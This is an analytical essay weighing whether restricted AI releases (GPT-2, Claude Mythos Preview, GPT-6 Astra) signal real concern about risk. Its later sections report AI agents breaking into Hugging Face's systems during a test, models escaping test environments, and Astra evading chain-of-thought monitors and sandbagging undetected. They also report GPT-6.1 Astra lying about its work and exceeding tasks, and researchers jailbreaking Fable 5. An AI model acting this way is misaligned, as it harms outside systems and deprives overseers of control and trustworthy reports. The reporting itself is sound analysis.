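Withholding the model also made it harder to study. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of a rival system called Grover, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller version, which was not enough for their research. They built their own model and showed that it could be adapted to detect text it had generated. Vanya Cohen, who helped build another copy, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that OpenAI was slowing work on countermeasures more than it was slowing imitators. Shevlane thinks researchers sometimes placed too much faith in openness, since a detector prevents little harm unless websites use it, but he agrees that OpenAI needed a better way to give researchers access.

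OpenAI gave up little money by withholding the full model. It had no product to sell in February 2019, so it did not lose the sales that can make a restricted release a costly signal. It still published the paper and received the scientific credit. It was also moving away from its non-profit structure and raising capital that year, so the attention was worth more to it than to a university department.

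OpenAI's main loss was goodwill among researchers, some of whom it would want to hire. Cameron said that the company had expected a backlash and had not been "naive about how badly this would pan out". Its willingness to lose that goodwill is some evidence of concern about risk, but a lab that cared more about investors and newspapers than about academic opinion could have accepted the same loss.

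In November, OpenAI published the full model for anyone to download, which is better evidence that it had not been saving the model for paying customers. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate who set out to copy GPT-2, had assumed that the company was hoarding information out of greed.

### Finishing the plan after others had caught up

Leahy announced in June that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google had given him for free. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explained the possible misuses to him but did not fully persuade him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument about norms convinced him to keep his copy private. The copy later proved much weaker than GPT-2.

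Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 also followed OpenAI's schedule and held back their larger models, even though AI21 thought OpenAI was overestimating the danger. But on August 22, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million version, Cohen and a fellow student at Brown University published a copy of the full-sized model. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user had to wait about four to seven months before downloading something similar to the full GPT-2.

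OpenAI waited until November 5 to release the full model. It noted that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release. By then the delay could prevent very little misuse. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, had told MIT Technology Review in August that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for the staged release to be very useful, but that it might set a precedent.

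Finishing the schedule therefore supports OpenAI's claim that it wanted to change how laboratories publish, but is weak evidence of how much it feared GPT-2. Finishing also required little sacrifice, because OpenAI was releasing the model as it had promised. The test would have been harder if the partners had found something alarming while other laboratories could not yet copy the model. Cameron acknowledged to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release. In its November post, OpenAI mentioned those models but emphasised the partners' findings, although in May it had openly listed the likelihood of replication as a factor.

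### Does the lack of harm prove that the warning was false?

No one has shown that GPT-2 flooded the internet with propaganda, and IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* describes the media's reaction as overblown in retrospect. OpenAI could still have believed its warning, since an honest forecaster can be wrong. A warning about a possible harm can also be reasonable even if the harm never happens.

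Suppose sincere labs warn about models that have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and insincere labs warn about models that have no chance of it. An observer who initially thinks a lab equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and then sees no harm follow its warning, should lower the probability that it is sincere only from 50% to 44%, because no harm would follow 80% of sincere warnings either. A long series of false alarms from the same lab would be much stronger evidence of either insincerity or poor judgement.

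The lack of observed harm is incomplete evidence that GPT-2 was harmless. People can rarely prove that a machine wrote a particular comment, and OpenAI warned in November that it could not be aware of every threat. Its statement about misuse also came before the full model was public, so OpenAI based it on the smaller versions and on other people's copies. The precautions are a weak explanation for the lack of harm, because anyone could download the full model from November onwards. The forecast was probably too pessimistic about GPT-2, whether or not it was sincere.

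Harm from GPT-2 would not have settled whether OpenAI's concern was sincere either, because a company can exaggerate a danger for publicity and turn out to be right. The staff's beliefs before the announcement are better evidence. Cameron's recollections suggest real worry, mixed with a wish to set an example and to shape the coverage. OpenAI's public hedging is consistent with this. The company lost nothing by admitting uncertainty, but it would have had little reason to do so if it wanted only a frightening headline.

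### GPT-2 as a precedent

Clark told MIT Technology Review that people building very advanced AI would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The GPT-2 release did become such an example. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats it as the standard case of staged release and notes that some researchers still recommended the method. It also describes how the method failed for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, at first let people use it only on hosted computers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

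*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access. Such a board might also have addressed the complaint that OpenAI had favoured reporters and a few partners.

In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved customers use it through an interface. OpenAI could charge these customers, monitor their use and cut off those who broke its rules, whereas it could not monitor or cut off people who had downloaded GPT-2. This made restrictions easier to enforce but harder to interpret as a sign of concern about risk, because a lab could now limit access and earn money through the same arrangement. Commentators who compared Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-2 in 2026 were comparing a commercial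 product with a model that OpenAI had given away.

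## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had paying customers it could have sold its new model to when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, not only for programming but also for research and office work. But the company released it only to selected organisations, and only for cybersecurity.

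### A restriction that Anthropic's own rules did not require

In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the restricted release largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In testing, the model found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and worked out how to exploit them without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, so Anthropic gave defenders access first.

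Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy covered known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, harmful acts by the model, and the automation of research, but not hacking. The company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone.

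A restriction that a company chooses freely is better evidence of concern than one its own rules require, provided the company has no other reason to impose it. But because no rule required this restriction, Anthropic had not said beforehand which test results would lead it to restrict a model or let it lift the restriction. Outsiders therefore could not accuse it of breaking a promise, however soon it lifted the restriction.

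Anthropic took some precautions before it could gain any publicity from them. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The review delayed access by just one day, and Anthropic is the only source for it, but nobody outside the company would have noticed if it had skipped the review.

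Anthropic's companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), rated the risk of the model acting harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models. Competitors could use that admission against Anthropic, so it is fairly good evidence of candour. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding and other work, which is consistent with the company's stated reason for the restriction, misuse by outsiders.

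### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source software.

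Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Split equally among some 50 organisations, the credits would come to about $2 million each. They cost Anthropic less than their list price, because it pays only for the chips and electricity. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was roughly five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best generally available model two months later.

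Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted all its users to have models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try out those safeguards on a less risky model. It was therefore planning a staged release of Mythos Preview's abilities, even though it restricted the model. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

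### Doubts about the thousands of flaws

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected that the company had left out information readers needed to judge this claim: a false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real), a proper comparison with existing security tools, and a clear account of how much of the work people had reviewed.

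These omissions matter because a tool can produce an impressive total by reporting everything that looks suspicious. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that people had checked 198 findings by hand and asked what had happened to the rest. Readers could reasonably assume that most of the others were real if the reviewers picked those 198 at random and confirmed nearly all of them, but could infer little about the total if the reviewers picked the most promising ones.

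Anthropic had anticipated some of these objections. It described three flaws that the software's developers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had tested the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the problem. This example compares the model with existing tools, but Anthropic chose it, and the company's broader benchmark comparison was with its own previous model. Anthropic also wrote that the model had found nearly all the flaws without human steering, but that does not establish who checked the results.

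For many flaws that were still open to attack, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. When the company later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not altered it since April. This is a sensible way to prove a finding without helping criminals, but it does not show how many false alarms the model raised.

Outsiders who put the model's results in context mostly found them less remarkable. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from a Mythos scan. Only one was a real flaw, and it was minor. AI Productivity quotes his conclusion that there was "no evidence" that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools, and notes that Anthropic had not publicly responded. Five findings are too few to estimate what share of the model's reports elsewhere are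 real flaws, and curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes there in the previous eight to ten months.

The security researcher Stanislav Fort tested whether eight cheap, freely available models could find a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had cited as an example. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* reports that all eight found it, and also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier: "You don’t need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." How much Fort's result counts against Anthropic depends on how much help the models had, because recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is far easier than searching a whole operating system for it.

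Tenable, a security company participating in Project Glasswing, also qualified the claims about the model's power. After testing the model for more than 500 hours, it concluded that this power came from combining the model with purpose-built software, detailed context and expert supervision (Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*). Tenable sells security products and expertise, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it had also used the model far more than most critics had.

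If the critics are right, Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's staff could still have believed it was that dangerous, particularly if they had seen thousands of alarming reports and checked only a few. The missing false-positive rate is consistent with a company seeking headlines, but also with one hurrying to warn people.

### The UK institute's simulated attacks

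The UK AI Security Institute provided better evidence of the model's ability. It gave Mythos Preview expert-level hacking exercises that no model it had tested could solve before April 2025. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to Patrowl, a security company that summarised the results.

The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. In April, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to finish the attack (Airbus Protect, 2026). In May, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts.

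The rise from three successes to six suggests that the newer version is better, but each version had only ten attempts. If the two were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time by luck. The more important result is that a model could finish the simulation at all. Success in a simulation does not mean that the model could take over 30% or 60% of real companies, whose networks vary and whose staff may notice an intruder.

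The institute did not stand to gain from sales of Claude, so its results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. They also make it easier to believe that the company's staff were worried, since they had real reason to be. But the results do not show why Anthropic restricted the model, which would have scored the same if the company had cared only about publicity or had too few chips to serve the public.

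### Four explanations

The best-known accusation came from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told the podcaster Ashlee Vance in April that the restriction was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit it was giving to participants, though they would have to pay once they had used it up. Altman also suggested that some people in the industry cite safety to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

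Others thought that Anthropic could not run the model for everyone. The newsletter BEP Research argued on the day of the launch that the constraint was "not primarily about safety" but about hardware, and that the price list was the most important document Anthropic had published. Large models need many chips for each answer, so a company without enough chips has to limit access.

Anthropic may also have restricted the release to please its largest customers by giving them something their competitors lacked. This explanation is compatible with the other three (Anthropic's stated reason, marketing and the shortage of chips), but the four lead to different expectations.

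| | Cyber misuse | Publicity | Scarce computing capacity | Advantage with large customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Restriction follows worrying test results | Announcement comes when attention is worth most | Restriction lasts while chips are short | Restriction starts while rivals have nothing as good |
| Partners | Maintainers of widely used software, including some who cannot pay | Famous names | Any group small enough to serve | The biggest spenders |
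| Price | Low or subsidised for defenders | No clear prediction | High enough to hold down demand | A premium for exclusive access |
| Later release | When safeguards against hacking are ready | Soon after attention fades | When capacity grows | Late, with the best version still reserved |
| Rivals | Developers of similarly capable models restrict them too | Rivals copy the method if it attracts attention | Only rivals short of chips restrict | Rivals give their own large customers early access |

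The timing fits all four. Anthropic decided on the restriction after its tests, and many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, which gave them time to start repairs, as a company that feared misuse would want. But Anthropic had also prepared its message carefully. In a draft blog post that leaked before the launch through a misconfigured website, the company warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Because Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, it is no better evidence of the company's private beliefs than the final announcement. Anthropic also had reason to value investors' opinion that spring, since it filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the next release in June.

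The choice of partners is a little more informative. Apple, Google and Microsoft maintain software that billions of people rely on, so a company worried about hacking would want to help them first. But they are also famous and rich, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so a wish to please big customers could also explain their selection. That motive is harder to see in the choice of the Linux Foundation and the smaller open-source projects. A company that only wanted to limit demand would also have little reason to forbid its partners from using the model for anything except security.

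Anthropic's prices are consistent with both concern about risk and commercial motives. It subsidised defenders at first, which fits with wanting them to fix flaws quickly, but software companies also often give new customers free credit in the hope that they will pay later. The high price after that supports BEP Research's argument, either because the model was expensive to run or because Anthropic wanted to discourage heavy use. In April there was no public version with a price to compare, so outsiders couldn't tell whether participants were paying extra for exclusivity.

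### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The comparison became possible on June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing's participants. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. The short interval limited the sales Anthropic gave up, which weakens the signal.

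Anthropic said the safeguards were now strong enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that screen out dangerous requests. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. On launch day, Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

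The classifiers covered hacking, most questions about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic presented distillation as a safety problem, since a copy might lack safeguards, but blocking it also protects the company's business. The blocks on biology and chemistry had no such benefit and turned away legitimate scientists. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy it said carried "real costs" with customers.

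Scarce capacity clearly also mattered. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to buy credits to use it until the company had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. If Anthropic struggled to serve the public in June with a model that cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, it would probably have struggled with Mythos Preview in April, so it might have limited access even if the model had been harmless. But in June it dealt with the shortage openly, through charges and usage limits that any customer could accept or decline.

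A shortage of chips cannot explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public once Fable 5 was on sale. The two versions need the same hardware for the same work, and lifting the blocks on hacking would have required no new model and let the company run fewer classifiers. A wish to reward large customers is also a poor explanation for the restriction. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both versions, whereas a company selling exclusivity would normally charge more for the restricted one.

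Anthropic kept the distinction as it released new versions. On October 6 it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply for fewer blocks on several models, including Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2, the latest version, is still only for vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Project Glasswing had meanwhile added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Users of the unblocked model increasingly included people who had applied and passed a check, as well as partners Anthropic had picked.

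Concern about misuse is therefore the best explanation for the restriction from June onwards, though that concern may include fear of lawsuits and regulators as well as fear of harm. The reason for the April restriction is less clear. Anthropic had a real security problem, probably had too few chips, and could expect a limited release to bring in customers and attention. Any one of these might have been enough reason to restrict the model.

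### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the June launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

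The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 because of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Project Glasswing's launch partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that such a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product. It supported the government's power to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

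According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Critics of Mythos Preview had made a similar argument in April, when Fort showed that cheaper models could find a flaw Anthropic had advertised. Anthropic's positions are compatible, because Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, and a powerful model can find easy flaws as well as hard ones. But Anthropic had used examples to impress the public in April before asking officials not to be impressed by them in June, and readers had good reason to want more evidence in both cases.

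Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company said that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

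The withdrawal is no evidence that Anthropic was worried, because the company acted under orders and argued against them. The new classifier is weak evidence too, because Anthropic needed the government's approval to resume sales. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. If it restricts one of those models, outsiders will have to consider whether officials asked it to.

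The dispute produced a proposal that could make warnings easier to judge. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can discover it. The comparison with existing tools was one of the things Khlaaf had found missing in April. If companies applied the same standard when announcing dangerous abilities, readers could tell whether a model finds flaws that no other tool can, rather than just many flaws.

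### Rivals adopt restrictions

Within three months of Altman's remarks, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI did this at the American government's request, so the restriction offers little support for any of the four explanations. The request suggests that officials took the danger from such models seriously, which is relevant to whether Mythos Preview was dangerous but not to what Anthropic believed.

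Google's decision in September to withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public is more useful evidence, because Google cited its own safety concerns. If developers independently restrict models once they become good enough at hacking, Anthropic's stated reason becomes more plausible. But Google had also had five months to watch how the restriction affected Anthropic's reputation and business, and it would have made the same announcement whether it feared what its model could do or wanted to advertise it.

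## GPT-6 Astra: limited access, paused training and a shelved successor

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the American government's request, but it slowed and restricted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own rules. Between July and October 2026, it also paused training twice and cancelled the release of an improved version. These steps are better evidence of what OpenAI believed than the GPT-5.6 preview is, although several followed incidents that would have forced any company to react.

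### The Hugging Face disclosure

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of hacking skill broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), writing that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some internal data. The company did not know which model was responsible and had informed law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own.

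OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the attack, though it could choose how to explain it. Forensic specialists were already investigating, and if they had traced the attack to OpenAI, its silence would have looked like a cover-up. A company that cared nothing about risk would also have confessed if it expected to be exposed. OpenAI's later admissions were more voluntary, since some of the organisations it notified might never have found out otherwise. A week after the first post, OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

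John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that the disclosure was part of "the same messaging campaign that began with the announcement of GPT-2 in ...". He said OpenAI ostensibly warns people that its technology is dangerous, but wants them to conclude that it is powerful and deserves large investments and privileged treatment from regulators. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, joked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team".

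OpenAI's wording partly supports them. The company described the incident as "unprecedented" and involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to its models. The following month, Marketing Brew found that OpenAI was advertising several jobs in communicating its safety work, including one for a "strategic narrative and impact lead".

Thickstun's reading explains OpenAI's wording better than it explains the event itself. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a forecast that nobody could check, whereas Hugging Face had confirmed this break-in before OpenAI said anything. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had already described it on July 20 as apparently one of the first documented attacks driven by an AI agent. The admission also led Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, to publicly demand the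 agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing, according to PR Daily's *The Scoop*. Rivals could now tell customers that OpenAI had lost control of its own test. A company looking for publicity would probably not choose such an event, but once it had happened, OpenAI had good reason to describe it in flattering terms.

Thickstun also argued that computer systems will remain at least as secure as they are now, and probably become more secure, if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools. His argument is about whether the models are dangerous, and OpenAI's staff may sincerely disagree with him even if he is right.

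Outsiders soon asked for more than OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on July 23, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it. On July 29 OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had been helping to check its understanding of the attack since early in its response. It also said that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour and would publish their findings. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had written that the models were after the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. These findings make it hard to argue that OpenAI invented or greatly inflated the incident,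 although they cannot show why it described the incident as it did.

### From a possible to a confirmed Critical rating

Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI was testing it separately, and on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top tier of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

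- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. The framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI had loosened parts of it since, but the company was acting on a rule it had written before it knew what it would have to give up to comply.

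OpenAI paused training for a different reason. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI said it had stopped "certain frontier training", including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success, until it had set higher security standards for them. It restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

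In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. Under expert supervision, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

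OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in 12. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

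### A Critical model on general sale

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, and said on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "over the coming days". The restriction on the whole model was very short compared with the nine weeks between Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. The limits on Astra's cyber features were more substantial. OpenAI gave the most advanced ones to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users.

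Those limits remained after the launch. According to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news article, OpenAI added further filters for risky security requests when it released Astra's successor in November, and was still working to extend Daybreak.

OpenAI also used the launch to promote Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's slogan in its headline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work. On September 1, OpenAI cited Astra's perfect ExploitBench score as evidence that the model needed exceptional safeguards. Two days later, the launch page listed the same score among Astra's achievements, next to its results in mathematics.

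OpenAI took some costly precautions that brought it little publicity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said it was monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools for misbehaviour, "with significant compute cost". This expense will continue for as long as OpenAI sells the model in this way. OpenAI had also warned customers that the monitoring might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A company interested only in sales would rather not interrupt paying customers, but it might accept the interruptions to avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

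The most damaging admission in the overview is that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

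OpenAI's admission that its monitoring was getting weaker makes Astra sound clever, but it also weakens the case for selling the model, because monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. The admission is therefore good evidence of candour, but mixed evidence of concern about risk, since OpenAI released the model after noticing the problem.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

In September, a research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and the company again paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

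On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

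Shelving the successor is, in some respects, OpenAI's most persuasive signal of concern about risk this year. The model had not harmed anyone outside the company, and OpenAI could have released it without outsiders knowing about the test results. The stated reason, that the model lies about its work, is also unflattering and would attract few customers.

But the same defects would have made GPT-6.1 Astra a bad product. OpenAI had designed it to handle longer tasks with less supervision, and a business that hands over such a task needs to know what the model did. A company that cared only about customer satisfaction might have shelved it too. Jain described the problem as a trade-off in which greater persistence came with more unauthorised behaviour, which fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know whether the defects were bad enough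 to drive customers away or only to worry the safety staff.

The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting on AI that Brockman was due to attend. A company about to meet the president gains from looking responsible, but news of a cancelled flagship model is an awkward start to a conference meant to attract developers. OpenAI also did not choose the date, unless it was the Journal's source.

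### What each step cost

The table groups the steps by what prompted them and roughly estimates what OpenAI lost. The delays are based on published dates, and the losses are inferences.

| Step | Prompted by | Delay | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of some frontier training | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Progress on future models |
| Hold on the large training run | Hugging Face incident | Up to about six weeks, ending August 28 | Progress on later versions of Astra |
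| Extra safeguards before Astra's launch | Test results | Up to about four weeks after August 7 | Early sales of Astra |
| Limits on Astra's cyber features | Critical rating | Still in place in some form in November | Sales to security users without approval |
| September training pause | Second incident | Less than two weeks | Progress on future models |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | 17 to 47 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Extra sales from an upgrade |

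Two weeks without training is a real loss for an AI lab. GPT-6.2 Astra launched only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so two weeks was nearly a fifth of the time between flagship models. But OpenAI paused only part of its training, and it could use the idle chips to serve customers or test safeguards.

The sales OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra depend on how much customers would have preferred it to GPT-6 Astra. For every $1 billion a month that GPT-6 Astra earned, an upgrade that raised sales by 10% would have brought in another $100 million a month. A delay of 17 to 47 days would have cost about $55 million to $155 million. A scandal that took 1% off OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion would have cost its investors $12.5 billion, about 80 times the higher estimate. Even managers who cared only about the share price could therefore have decided to wait.

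Customers also had other OpenAI models to use in the meantime. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old at the time of the cancellation, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, judging by the prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

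It is less certain how good a substitute GPT-6.1 Sol was. By OpenAI's own figures, its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test, which suggests that many customers could use the cheaper line without giving up much. Such a substitute keeps customers from leaving, but those who switch pay OpenAI much less for the same number of tokens. If OpenAI was short of chips, it may also have preferred to sell smaller models, in which case it lost less by shelving the larger one.

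Rivals gained some ground in the autumn, though probably not much. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, and Fable 5.2 by November. But Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public at the end of September, so customers who wanted a more powerful model than Astra could not switch to Google's best one.

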